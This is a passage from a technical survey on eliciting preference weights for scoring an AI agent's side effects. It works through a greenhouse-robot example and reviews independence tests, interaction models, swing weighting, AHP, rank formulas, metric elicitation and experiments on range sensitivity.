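1. Choose two attributes, hold the others at their best levels, and find two outcomes that the user considers equally bad.
2. Move a third attribute to a bad level in both outcomes.
3. Ask whether they are still equally bad. If not, adjust one of them until they are.
4. Repeat with other levels of the third attribute, and then with other attributes.

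Suppose the greenhouse user says 20 litres of water on the floor is as bad as a 60-minute delay. The interviewer then asks the user to imagine that, in both cases, the robot has also left broken lamps connected to the power. Water is now dangerous, so the user says 5 litres is as bad as the delay.

No additive function can represent these answers. The first means that 20 litres and an hour's delay cause equal losses, and the second means that 5 litres and an hour's delay do too. The user would then have to be indifferent between 5 litres and 20, which is plainly false. With straight lines, the first answer gives W = D and the second gives W = 4D, and changing the shape of the curves does not remove the contradiction.

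Water and delay are therefore not preferentially independent of the lamps. Asking an easier question, such as whether the user always wants less water, would not have revealed the problem, because the user wants less water in both situations.

People also give slightly different answers to the same question, so the interviewer needs to tolerate small differences. For a related test with gambles, Abdellaoui and Gonzales suggest trying three evenly spaced levels of the other attribute and accepting answers that match within reasonable error. A change from 20 litres to 18 might be noise, but a change to 5 probably isn't. Repeating the first question at the end of the interview would show roughly how much this user's answers vary.

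Testing difference independence requires a separate question. The interviewer could ask whether mopping up 5 litres is as big an improvement when the lamps beside the water are intact as when they are broken and live. The choice between the two robots is enough to test additive independence.

### Redefining the attributes

Failures of independence are easy to find. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a diner who wants red wine with beef but white wine with fish. They also report that many authors blame such failures almost entirely on a poor choice of attributes.

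In the greenhouse, "water on the floor" covers both a mess to clean up and, near live lamps, a danger of electric shock or fire. The scorer can make each a separate attribute. The user's first answer equates mopping up 20 litres with an hour's delay, so mopping up 5 litres counts for D/4 if the work is proportional to the volume. Spilling 5 litres beside live lamps is as bad as the whole hour, so the danger accounts for the remaining 3D/4. One set of weights now fits both answers.

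The new attribute also makes more sense to the user, who cares about fire rather than litres of water. But somebody has to work out the danger from the recorded state. That is easy when the record shows which lamps have power and where the water is, and much harder when the danger depends on what people will do next.

### Models with interactions

The alternative is to keep the attributes and change the formula. A multiplicative function has one additional constant, k:

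1 + k·u(x) = Π_i [1 + k·k_i·u_i(x_i)].

The constants k_i act as weights. For two attributes, the formula becomes u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁k₂·u₁u₂, and setting k to 0 gives the weighted sum. If k is positive, each attribute is worth more when the other is at a good level. If k is negative, the attributes can substitute for each other.

A file and its backup are an example of the second kind. Let u₁ be 1 if the original survives and u₂ be 1 if the backup does. With k₁ = k₂ = 1 and k = −1, the value is 1 as long as either copy exists and 0 if the agent deletes both. A weighted sum with equal weights would count losing one copy as half as bad as losing the document.

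The multiplicative form cannot fix the greenhouse score. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum when all the factors are positive, so the trade-off between water and delay still does not depend on the lamps. The form helps when difference independence or additive independence fails but preferential independence holds.

A multilinear function can represent the greenhouse user, because it has a separate interaction constant for each group of attributes. Only one is needed here. Let each small letter be the fraction of an attribute's range that a run loses, and let b be 1 if there are live broken lamps and 0 otherwise. Then

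loss = L·l + W·w + D·d + P·p + c·b·w.

The user's first answer gives W = D. The second gives (W + c)/4 = D, so c = 3D.

In a third run, the robot leaves two live broken lamps and 5 litres of water. The loss is L/2 + D, but the plain sum gives L/2 + D/4. If the loss from delay rises evenly with time, the plain sum is too low by the equivalent of a 45-minute delay. The comparison between runs A and B does not change, because neither run combines water with broken lamps.

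Including every possible interaction is impractical because, with 20 features, the full multilinear form has 2^20 − 1 constants, or 1,048,575. Abdellaoui and Gonzales report that Keeney and Raiffa, among others, advise analysts to consider only the additive and multiplicative forms when there are four or more features. Generalized additive models are a compromise that suits agent scores better. They add values for small groups of features, which may overlap, and allow any interaction within a group. The greenhouse needs one group for lamps and water, one for delay and one for the pail. Even allowing an interaction for every pair of 20 features takes only 210 constants, most of which would probably be zero.

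### What stakeholders and experts accepted

Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, gave a simplified version of the test to people with a stake in a real decision. Ruhr University Bochum, a large German university, had to decide how to supply its campus with carbon-free energy by 2045. The researchers elicited eleven sets of preferences from university managers, staff, students, energy experts and others. They showed these people hypothetical options that did well on some objectives and badly on others, and asked about indifference between them.

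The stakeholders "largely rejected" the implications of adding. The researchers therefore combined the objectives with a weighted power mean,

V = (Σ_i w_i v_i^γ)^(1/γ),

which is the ordinary weighted sum when γ = 1. They set γ to 0.2. Take two equally weighted objectives, and compare an option that scores 0.5 on both with an option that scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. A weighted sum gives each option 0.5. The power mean still gives the balanced option 0.5, but gives the lopsided one about 0.03.

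This result is consistent with preferential independence, though it is easy to misread as a failure of it. Raising a number to the power 1/γ does not change the order of the options, so the power mean ranks them exactly as the sum Σ w_i v_i^0.2 does. In the researchers' model, then, trade-offs between two objectives still do not depend on a third. The stakeholders objected to the idea that good performance on one objective could fully make up for bad performance on another. An analyst can accommodate that objection by changing the shape of the value curves, without any interaction terms. No such change would help the greenhouse user. An analyst can distinguish these cases by changing a third attribute and asking again.

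River experts had similar reservations in an earlier study, *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold* (Langhans and Lienert, 2016). The researchers interviewed six specialists about how to judge the ecological state of a Swiss river, explained three ways of combining scores, and let them choose one for each part of the assessment. The experts chose the multiplicative rule in 37 of 49 cases and the additive rule in the other 12. One expert wanted the additive rule throughout. With equal weights, the additive rule would let flourishing bottom-dwelling organisms fully make up for fish in a very bad state, which most of the experts did not want.

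These experts chose a rule after hearing its consequences explained, which is a less direct test than the interview. Both studies are also small and concern environmental planning. They give good reason to check an additive score before trusting it, but they are weak evidence of how often preferences about an agent's side effects would fail the check.

### Hard limits

Some outcomes may be so bad that no gain elsewhere could offset them. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine a firm for which no profit would make a project in the cocaine trade as acceptable as a software project. Their theorem can still apply to this firm if the range of possible profits is limited, because the weight on the firm's reputation can be larger than the greatest possible gain from profit. Similarly, a greenhouse score could give a fire more weight than everything else combined, but that weight would need revising whenever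 someone added enough minor features to outweigh the fire.

A strict priority, such as Weld and Etzioni's "dont-disturb" constraint, needs no such revision. When harm is a matter of degree and avoiding any increase in it takes priority over everything else, the strict priority violates the Archimedean condition, so no finite weight can represent it.

A practical score can combine a limit with a sum, so that any run that crosses the limit fails and weights rank the rest. This can also restore independence. For example, if any water near a live broken lamp counts as a failure, every remaining run has either a dry floor or safe lamps. The user's 5-litre answer then no longer applies to any of them, and the fixed weights with W = D are valid again.

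The disadvantage of a hard limit is that half a litre near a lamp fails a run just as 20 litres would. Somebody must also decide where to set the limit, and agent benchmarks often set it at what the user authorized. The minimum rule, the third option that Langhans and Lienert offered their experts, resembles a hard limit. It gives the whole outcome the score of its worst part, much as Khurdi's severity grades do for database damage, so improving the other parts cannot change the result.

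### Testing hundreds of features

One objection is that nobody could run these interviews for a state with hundreds of features, because mutual preferential independence applies to every group of attributes, and even 20 attributes form more than a million groups.

Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, proved that establishing that a utility function is either additive or multiplicative takes only as many assumptions as there are attributes, so 20 attributes need 20 assumptions. Each assumption concerns either trade-offs between two attributes or gambles on one. If 300 fluents were treated as separate attributes, checking the 300 assumptions would take several questions each, more than any user would answer.

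Combining fluents into attributes, as with the four lamps, reduces the work further, but it remains considerable. Langhans and Lienert interviewed each expert twice, for two to five hours each time, to build assessments with between 37 and 61 attributes per expert. Bergup and colleagues interviewed sixteen people in their first round and twelve in the second, mainly because of time constraints. A benchmark designer could pay a panel to do this once for a type of task, but a person who wants some plants watered will not do it.

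The size of an additive model is no evidence that anyone tested it. Smith and Dyer cite a model with 134 attributes, built to compare 43 system concepts for the US Air Force. The analysts who built it wrote only that they had used standard techniques, and did not mention the strength-of-preference assumptions behind them.

Testing only the likely interactions is more realistic. Interactions tend to arise where one kind of damage changes the consequences of another, as with water and electricity or a file and its backup. Somebody who knows the setting can list the likely pairs and ask users about them. The scorer can then check which pairs occur together in the recorded runs, since an interaction affects the scores only if a run contains both kinds of damage. This approach can miss interactions that nobody thought to list, but searching the records for changes that often happen together would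 catch some of them.

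## Procedures for eliciting weights

When a user's preferences pass these tests, the greenhouse score still requires four weights, one each for lamps, water, delay and the pail. Few people could state them directly, so analysts ask easier questions and calculate the weights from the answers.

### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the user imagines a disaster and decides what to put right first. For the greenhouse, the interview goes as follows.

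1. The user imagines every attribute at its worst: four broken lamps, 20 litres of water on the floor, an hour's delay and the pail out of place.
2. The interviewer offers to restore one attribute to its best level. The user chooses the lamps, and that swing gets 100 points.
3. The user rates the other swings against the lamps. Drying the floor is worth 40 points, saving the hour is also worth 40, and returning the pail is worth 20.
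4. The interviewer divides each number by the total, 200, so that the weights add up to 1.
5. The interviewer checks the answers against each other.

| | Points | Weight | Loss in run A | Loss in run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps (4 broken to 0) | 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Water (20 litres to 0) | 40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Delay (60 minutes to 0) | 40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Pail (out of place to in place) | 20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
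| Total | 200 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Run B was three times as bad as run A by the bare count. With these weights, run A is 1.25 times as bad as run B, assuming value falls evenly along each range. The margin is thin, and the runs would have tied if the user had given the pail 30 points.

The check in step 5 assumes that points can be added. Pape (2020), in *Prioritising Data Items for Business Analytics*, gives the example of two swings rated at 33% and 67% of the top one, which together should be worth as much as the top one. The greenhouse user's points for water, delay and pail total 100, so fixing all three should be exactly as good as fixing the lamps. If the user clearly prefers one to the other, either some of the points are wrong or the losses do not add as a weighted sum requires.

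To help personnel departments decide which data to store, Pape needed weights for 55 decisions. He arranged them in a tree, asked people to compare only items on the same branch, and multiplied the weights down the tree. On average the volunteers took 10 minutes for the top level, 25 for the middle and 30 for the bottom, and only eight of the 24 people he interviewed weighted the bottom level. A benchmark with dozens of attributes could use a tree too, but the user would then have to judge whole branches. To weight a "property damage" branch, for example, the user would have to picture everything on it going from worst to best at once, which is harder than picturing a change in a single attribute.

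Swing weighting is also awkward when people disagree about which end of a scale is better. Bergup and colleagues used it with their campus stakeholders, taking the ranges from 691 computer-generated energy plans. One stakeholder gave diversity of energy sources a weight of zero because more kinds of technology would mean more staff. Another declined to weight the environmental objectives, saying that long experience in the field made general statements difficult.

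The greenhouse result depends on the assumed straight lines as well as the points. An analyst can check for a curve by bisection, asking the user what amount of water is halfway in badness between a dry floor and 20 litres. Suppose the user says 5 litres, because any real spill means fetching the mop. Run B's water then adds 0.10 to its total instead of 0.05, which raises the total to 0.25 and ties the runs. Bergup and colleagues had limited interview time, so they used bisection for the most important attributes and assumed straight lines for the rest.

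### How weights depend on ranges

Suppose the scorer finds that no robot breaks more than two lamps and shortens the lamp range to 0–2. On a straight-line scale, mending two lamps is worth half as much as mending four, so the points for lamps should fall from 100 to 50. Run A now covers the whole lamp range instead of half, which cancels the drop in points.

| Lamp range | Points for lamps | Run A | Run B | A ÷ B |
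|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 0–2, adjusted | 50 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 1.25 |
| 0–2, not adjusted | 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 |

If a user keeps the lamps at 100 because lamps matter to them as much as before, the ratio doubles even though their preferences haven't changed.

The necessary adjustment is easy to overlook because the largest swing always gets 100 points. Lamps are still the largest swing on the shorter range, so a fresh interview would give them 100 again. The correct points for water, delay and pail would then be 80, 80 and 40. Experiments have found that many people adjust too little, so an interviewer should read the ranges aloud with every question and not just print them at the top of the form.

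### Outcomes outside the range, and local and global scales

A person scoring agents does not know in advance what outcomes the next run will produce, unlike a person choosing between three cars, who knows all the prices. For example, a robot will eventually have a spill as large as 25 litres.

The simplest way to score a spill beyond the 20-litre range is to extend the line. A spill of 25 litres is 1.25 times the range, so the loss is 1.25 × 0.20 = 0.25. That is reasonable for a slightly larger spill but not for 500 litres, which might ruin the floor. Capping the loss at 0.20 is worse, because a robot that had already spilled 20 litres could then spill more without increasing its loss. If large spills are likely to recur, the scorer should widen the range and revise the weight. With a straight line, widening the range to 25 litres raises the points for water from 40 to 50, and run A is still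 1.25 times as bad as run B. A kind of harm that is not on the list, such as a cracked window, needs its own attribute, and the user has to rate its swing against that of at least one other attribute.

Starting with a wider range makes such repairs rarer. In *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Monat (2009) distinguishes local scales from global scales. Local scales run from the worst to the best level among the available options, while global scales run between levels that the user considers terrible and excellent. He reports that analysts like local scales because they are convenient, bring out small differences, and make a failure of preferential independence less likely.

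His main example is a buyer choosing among three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. A local scale stretches the $200 price spread over the full 0–10 range. The cheapest car then wins with 7.0, although it is worst or tied for worst on every other attribute. The most expensive car, which is best on all the others, comes last with 3.0 (the paper misprints this as 0.3). If the price scale instead runs from $12,000 to $20,000 and the fuel economy scale from 12 to 35 miles per gallon, with performance and style left on their original 0–10 scales, the same weights put the most expensive car first, with 5.5 against 5.0 and 4.9.

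The error comes from combining a local scale with a weight for price in general. A buyer who thought about the swing from $16,100 to $15,900 would hardly give it a weight of 0.7. Monat proposes keeping general importance weights but using global scales, and he tested this on 42 graduate students and staff with three similar cars priced around $23,000. His method ranked the middle car above the cheapest for every participant. Swing weighting with local scales ranked the cheapest above the middle one for six of them, and Monat counts these results as errors. But the middle car cost $100 more, and it is not a mistake to prefer the $100 to one more mile per gallon and a point of style. Monat also chose the cars to expose the weakness of local scales. His more useful finding is that two-thirds of the participants preferred giving importance weights, often because they found it more intuitive.

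Swing weights work with global scales, although Monat doubts that they belong together because using both seems to correct for the range twice. Suppose the greenhouse has 40 lamps and the scorer sets the lamp range at 0–40. With water still at 40 points, the swing for lamps is now worth 1,000. Run A's two lamps are a twentieth of the range and deduct 50 points, as before. If the user instead gives lamps an importance of 100 regardless of the range, the same two lamps deduct 5 points against run B's 40, and run B looks eight times as bad as run A. A global scale with fixed importance weights can therefore be as wrong as a local one, in the opposite direction.

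People also place the ends of a global scale very differently. In Monat's experiment, the price people called terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, so at least one person's terrible price was below the price of every car on offer. A benchmark designer would do better to fix one range for everyone that covers nearly all runs but is narrow enough to imagine, then ask for swing weights over that range and publish it with the weights.

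### Matching trade-offs

Instead of rating swings, the user can balance one kind of harm against another. The interviewer describes two outcomes that differ on two attributes and adjusts one of them until the user finds both equally bad. Suppose the user settles on these matches:

- One broken lamp is as bad as 12.5 litres of water.
- An hour's delay is as bad as 20 litres of water.
- A pail out of place is as bad as 10 litres of water.

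If the scales are linear, the matches become L/4 = (12.5/20)W, D = W and P = W/2. Since the weights add up to 1, L = 0.50, W = 0.20, D = 0.20 and P = 0.10, the same weights that swing weighting gives. If a scale is curved, the analyst reads the losses off the curve instead of using fractions of the range.

The user never has to think about ranges. If the scorer later doubles the water range to 40 litres, the three answers still hold, and the scorer can use them to calculate the new weights. The same questions also test preferential independence, so one interview can serve both purposes.

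The drawback is a more demanding interview. Finding an exact point of indifference can take several attempts for each pair. The interviewer cannot adjust a yes-or-no feature such as the pail, so they have to match it with an amount of something else. Some matches are also unpleasant to think about. A user may refuse to say how many minutes of delay would be as bad as a cut hand, and if pressed for a number would probably give a careless one.

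### Ratings and rankings

The quickest method is to have people rate each attribute's importance from 0 to 10, then divide each rating by the total. In Monat's version, which he used for the cars, people rank the attributes, give the top one 100 points and rate the others in proportion. This resembles swing weighting, except that Monat told participants to disregard the actual cars.

Pape gives two reasons for distrusting such ratings. People may understand a 5 on the scale differently, and they may rate how much an activity matters rather than the value of improving it, which the score requires. Running the payroll is vital to a company, but most Western companies already do it well enough, so a better payroll is worth little. Similarly, a user could rate the importance of lamps 10 out of 10 when the worst damage in any run was a scratched lampshade. The question about importance feels natural,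 so people answer it readily without having a range of outcomes in mind. Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that many analysts who are unfamiliar with the theory assess weights from importance alone. Parnell and Trainor use a swing weight matrix, a grid that sorts attributes both by importance and by how much they vary.

Ranking requires even less from the user, who only puts the swings in order. A formula then turns each rank r among n attributes into a weight. The table applies five formulas to the greenhouse, with lamps ranked first, water and delay tied for second and third place, and the pail last. The second column gives each weight before normalizing.

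| Formula | Weight for rank r | Lamps | Water + delay | Pail | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sum | n + 1 − r | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Rank reciprocal | 1/r | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Sum reciprocal | 1/r + (n + 1 − r)/n | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.218 | 0.223 |
| Equal ratio | 0.716^(r−1) | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Rank order centroid | 1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/n | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

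Applied to the same ranking, three of the formulas rate run B as worse and two rate run A as worse. The user gave lamps far more points than anything else, and a ranking can't show the size of that gap.

*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compares eight such formulas with a large set of weights that analysts had elicited from real decision makers. Sum reciprocal weights were closest to the elicited weights on average. Equal ratio weights, with the ratio of 0.716 used above, did just as well on three of the four measures of closeness, and rank sum weights generally came next. Under all three formulas, the run that this user considers worse gets the better score. Because a formula that fits most people can still be wrong for one person, ranks are better suited to drafting a benchmark than to comparing two agents with similar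 scores. A scorer could also keep every set of weights that fits the ranking instead of choosing one.

### Pairwise comparison and the principal eigenvector

In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, the user compares attributes two at a time. The user says which is more important and by how much, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose the greenhouse user gives the six answers above the diagonal in this table. The analyst then fills in the cells below the diagonal with their reciprocals.

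| | Lamps | Water | Delay | Pail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Water | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Delay | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Pail | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

These answers do not quite fit together. If lamps are three times as important as water, and water three times as important as the pail, then lamps should be nine times as important as the pail, but the user said five. The method finds compromise weights w that satisfy

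Aw = λw,

where A is the table and λ is the largest number for which this is possible. The solution is called the principal eigenvector. To compute it, start with equal weights, multiply them by the table, divide by the total, and repeat until the weights stop changing. Here they settle at 0.52, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.08, which give losses of 0.26 for run A and 0.18 for run B.

If the answers were perfectly consistent, λ would equal n, the number of attributes. Any inconsistency makes λ larger, so Saaty defined a consistency index, (λ − n)/(n − 1). Dividing it by the average index for tables filled in at random, which is about 0.90 when n = 4, gives the consistency ratio. The usual advice is to ask again if the ratio is above 0.10. In the example, λ is 4.04 and the ratio is 0.016, well below that threshold despite the conflict between five and nine. If the user had called lamps and pail equally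 important and kept the other answers, the ratio would have been about 0.24.

A low ratio shows that the answers agree with one another, but the user may still have had the wrong ranges in mind. Asking "How much more important are lamps than water?" has the same flaw as asking for a direct rating, so the interviewer should ask about swings instead. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 6 for 4 attributes to 190 for 20, whereas swing weighting needs 19 ratings for 20 attributes after the user has chosen the top swing. Pape considered the method technically just as suitable as swing weighting, but chose swing weighting because it needs fewer comparisons and is easier for non-experts to follow. The scale is a further obstacle for agents that can do serious damage, because no answer can make a fire more than nine times as bad as a misplaced pail unless the analyst builds up the difference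 through intermediate harms.

### Metric elicitation

Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. A program that screens for cancer can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm, and somebody has to decide how much worse a miss is. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) proposes working this out from a person's choices between pairs of classifiers, a method it calls metric elicitation.

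In the simplest case, the score is

a·TN + (1 − a)·TP,

where TP is the share of all patients who have cancer and whom the program flags, TN is the share who do not have it and whom the program clears, and a is the unknown weight. The best program for a given weight is one that flags a patient whenever the estimated probability of cancer is at least a. Finding the weight is therefore the same as finding the person's favorite threshold. As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, the person's score for the program climbs to a single peak and then falls.

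This makes a form of binary search possible. The computer marks the ends, midpoint and quarter points of the interval that could contain the peak, and the person compares the programs at neighbouring points, which takes four comparisons. The answers show which half of the interval holds the peak, and the next round searches that half. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the number of comparisons by more than a constant factor. They allow for wrong answers when the person finds two programs nearly equal, and show that the resulting error is bounded. But they assume that the person has a fixed weight.

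Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried the method on ten college-educated people aged 25 to 28. Participants saw charts of how two cancer-screening programs would perform on 100 patients and chose the one they would want their doctor to use. The search stopped once the interval was narrower than 0.05, which takes five rounds. Participants then compared 15 random pairs without knowing the search was over. For nine participants, the elicited metric predicted at least 13 of the 15 choices, and for the tenth it predicted 11.

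The weights varied far more than this agreement suggests. A missed cancer was 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm by one participant's weights and 31 times as bad by two others'. Everyone could say which error was worse, but nobody was fully confident about how much worse, which is a good reason to use comparisons. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the study had no baseline. A single weight for all ten people might have predicted many of the same choices, since some random pairs are easy for anyone who fears a missed cancer more than a false alarm.

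Comparing charts of error rates is an unusual task, and participants said that a description of how each error would affect a patient would have helped. Two greenhouse runs are easier to picture. The search is also simpler, because an interviewer can invent any outcome, whereas a classifier usually cannot reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. The interviewer could ask whether a misplaced pail is worse than 10 litres of water, then try 5 or 15 depending on the answer. Five questions narrow a 20-litre range to less than a litre, so the three ratios behind the greenhouse weights would take 15 questions. This is trade-off matching, except that the respondent does not have to name a point of indifference.

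### Asking which features an agent may change

A user who cannot supply weights may still be able to say what is off limits. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of a state into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those whose status is unknown. The agent treats the unknown ones as off limits until the user says otherwise.

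Asking about every feature would be tedious, so the agent first discards the questions whose answers could not affect its plan. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch across a room. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes involve moving one of two boxes or opening a door. The robot has reason to ask about all of these, but not about a third box and another door, because no optimal plan would disturb them whatever the user allowed.

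If the agent may ask only once, about k features, it chooses the set with the smallest maximum regret, meaning how much better another set of k questions could have turned out under the least favorable answers. This method assumes that the agent already has a safe plan and wants a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with an agent that has no safe plan yet. This agent asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, using rough probabilities that the user will permit each change. In a small example with two routes that both require the same change, asking about the shared feature first takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 when starting with the feature most likely to be allowed.

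Both papers tested their methods only in simulated grid worlds, so the tests measured how well the methods chose questions but not whether people could answer them. Both also assume that the user understands each feature and that permission for one change does not depend on another change. But a greenhouse user might well allow a wet floor, except beside broken lamps that are still live.

People find it much easier to say whether an agent may do something than to give a weight. But permissions, like Weld and Etzioni's strict priorities, cannot rank two runs that break the same rule. Asking for permission is also unnatural when the honest answer is "a little", as it would be for most people asked whether a robot may spill water.

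Asking beforehand also changes what the score measures. If a robot asks "May I get the floor wet?", a user who expected a pail has reason to wonder how. If the user then learns about the hose and agrees, a wet floor no longer departs from the expected state. A scorer should therefore record the user's expectation after any such questions, or the agent will lose points for a change the user has approved.

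## Controlled experiments on how people judge weights

All of these procedures produce weights, even if people's answers don't mean what the arithmetic assumes. Experimenters check the answers by changing one thing and asking again. Changing an attribute's range should change the weights by a predictable amount, while switching to another method, dividing an attribute into parts, or starting from a different number should make no difference.

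### Changing the range

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, asked 24 psychology students to weight six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a liquefied-gas plant. The students used the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique (SMART), in which people give the least important attribute 10 points and rate the others as multiples of it. The researchers told them to take ranges into account and gave them a worked example. They then changed one range in each problem, for example from 0–20 break-ins a year to 0–15, and asked for new weights.

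Four students could not follow the instructions. The other 20 gave 40 revised weights, of which 19 moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction and 5 stayed the same. Only one of the 40 was correct. One student should have raised the weight on environmental damage from 0.27 to 0.43, but lowered it to 0.23. The errors changed which option came out best in only 3 of the 40 cases. The required changes were mostly small, so random variation in the answers could have hidden a real attempt to adjust.

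The second experiment made the need to adjust the weights much more obvious. Another 69 students saw three cars described by only two attributes, fuel economy and the car's weight, and were told that the experimenter considered fuel economy twice as important. They then imagined that every car's fuel economy doubled, which changed the range from 10–30 miles per gallon to 20–60. On the experimenter's straight-line scale, the ratio of the importance weights should rise from 2:1 to 4:1. Of the 34 students who were asked whether the importance weights should change at all, 24 said no and 5 gave the right answer. The other 35 were told that a change was necessary, but 14 of them changed the ratio in the wrong direction and only one got it right.

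In the car example, a student thinking about fuel bills had a reason to lower the weight, although the experimenter's scale ruled this out. Over 100 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. But neither fuel savings nor the experimenter's scale supports leaving the weights unchanged, as most of the first group did.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, later tested two methods of measuring weights and found that, with both, people adjusted their weights to the attribute's range less than theory requires. The shortfall was smaller when the researchers inferred weights by regression than when people stated ratios directly. Von Nitzsch and Weber also developed an index that is 0 when people ignore the range and 1 when they adjust fully, and according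 to Monat, it averaged 0.34 in their study.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found in two experiments that direct ratings of importance did not change with an attribute's range. Swing weights and trade-off weights did change, but less than they should have. Monat gives index values of 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs.

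The greenhouse example shows how these values could affect a score. In that example, halving the lamp range should halve the points for lamps. The table treats the index as the share of this adjustment that a user makes, which is only a rough interpretation.

| | Index | Points for lamps | Run A ÷ run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adjustment | 1 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Trade-offs | 0.63–0.78 | 61–69 | 1.53–1.71 |
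| Swing weights | 0.62 | 69 | 1.73 |
| Direct ratings | 0.12 | 94 | 2.35 |

Fischer's explanation is that people take more account of ranges when a question makes them compare a change in one attribute with a change in another. Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, got results that fit this. Weights from direct ratings and from the analytic hierarchy process were significantly less sensitive to the range than swing and trade-off weights. Lin had tried to make the analytic hierarchy process more sensitive with a "bottom-up" procedure, in which people judge the options before they weight the attributes, but concluded that this might not solve the problem.

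Swing weighting is therefore better than asking about importance, but it does not remove the error. When a benchmark's ranges change, recalculating the old weights is safer than asking people for new ones. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt describe a 1977 case in which Otway and Edwards recalculated the weights given by nuclear-waste experts who had considered much wider ranges than the actual sites covered.

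### Changing the method

Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had 200 people weight attributes of possible nuclear waste storage sites in the United States. They used ratio judgments, swing weighting, trade-offs and pricing out, which puts a money value on a change in each attribute. The researchers checked whether each person's answers agreed within a method, whether the methods agreed with one another, and whether the results matched weights that Department of Energy managers had given.

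No method did best on all three checks. Ratio and swing weights were consistent and agreed fairly well with each other, but they did not match the managers' weights well. Pricing out gave weights unlike the other methods' but came closest to the managers' weights. Trade-offs respond best to ranges, but they had the worst internal consistency, which is a serious drawback.

The comparison with the managers is hard to interpret. The managers may have had different values from the participants, and their weights also came from an elicitation, which may have introduced errors. A match might show that a method finds the weights an experienced official would defend, or only that the two groups made similar mistakes.

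Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, ran a larger comparison over the internet with 407 participants, most of them students. Each participant named three jobs they might realistically take, chose two to five attributes, and weighted them with five methods in random order. The analytic hierarchy process came in two versions, one with the standard 1 to 9 scale and one with a "balanced" scale that gives most of the same verbal answers smaller values. The table shows how many times as important participants considered their top attribute compared with their second. Each entry is the range of averages across the groups that used the method.

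| Method | Top attribute ÷ second attribute |
|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 1.2–1.5 |
| Direct rating | 1.3–1.6 |
| Trade-offs | 1.4–1.6 |
| SMART | 1.5–1.8 |
| Analytic hierarchy process, balanced scale | 2.2–2.4 |
| Analytic hierarchy process, standard scale | 3.8–3.9 |

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen trace the differences to the numbers people used. In swing weighting, 62% of participants gave only multiples of ten, and in SMART, 44% did. Hardly anyone went above 100 in SMART or below 10 in swing weighting, although both methods allow it. In the analytic hierarchy process, people seemed to respond to the words and ignore the numbers behind them. They chose "strongly more important" about equally often on two scales that give it different values: in 22% of comparisons on the standard scale, where it means a ratio of 5, and in 18% on the balanced scale, where it means 2.33.

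The researchers suggest that the numbers may reflect only how people rank the attributes. Someone with two attributes might give 100 and 80, and someone with three might give 100, 80 and 50, by counting down in convenient steps. The greenhouse user's points were also all multiples of ten, and the verdict on runs A and B depended on one such step, which people take without much thought.

The five methods agreed more on the ranking of jobs than on the weights. All five put the same job first for 69% of participants and gave the same complete ranking for 56%. Random rankings of three jobs would almost never agree so well. But these figures overstate how well the weights agreed, because a job that is best on every attribute wins under any weights. Agreement is harder to reach when each of two runs does better on some attributes, as in the greenhouse example.

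Participants also gave some trade-off answers that they could hardly have meant. About one in ten (35 of 373) adjusted an attribute to its worst level, which implied that another attribute had no weight. Another 36 were perfectly consistent only because they treated all their attributes as equally important. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen object to using trade-off weights as the standard for judging other methods. Their participants worked alone, without examples, and could not go back, so an interviewer might have caught many of these errors.

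### Splitting an attribute

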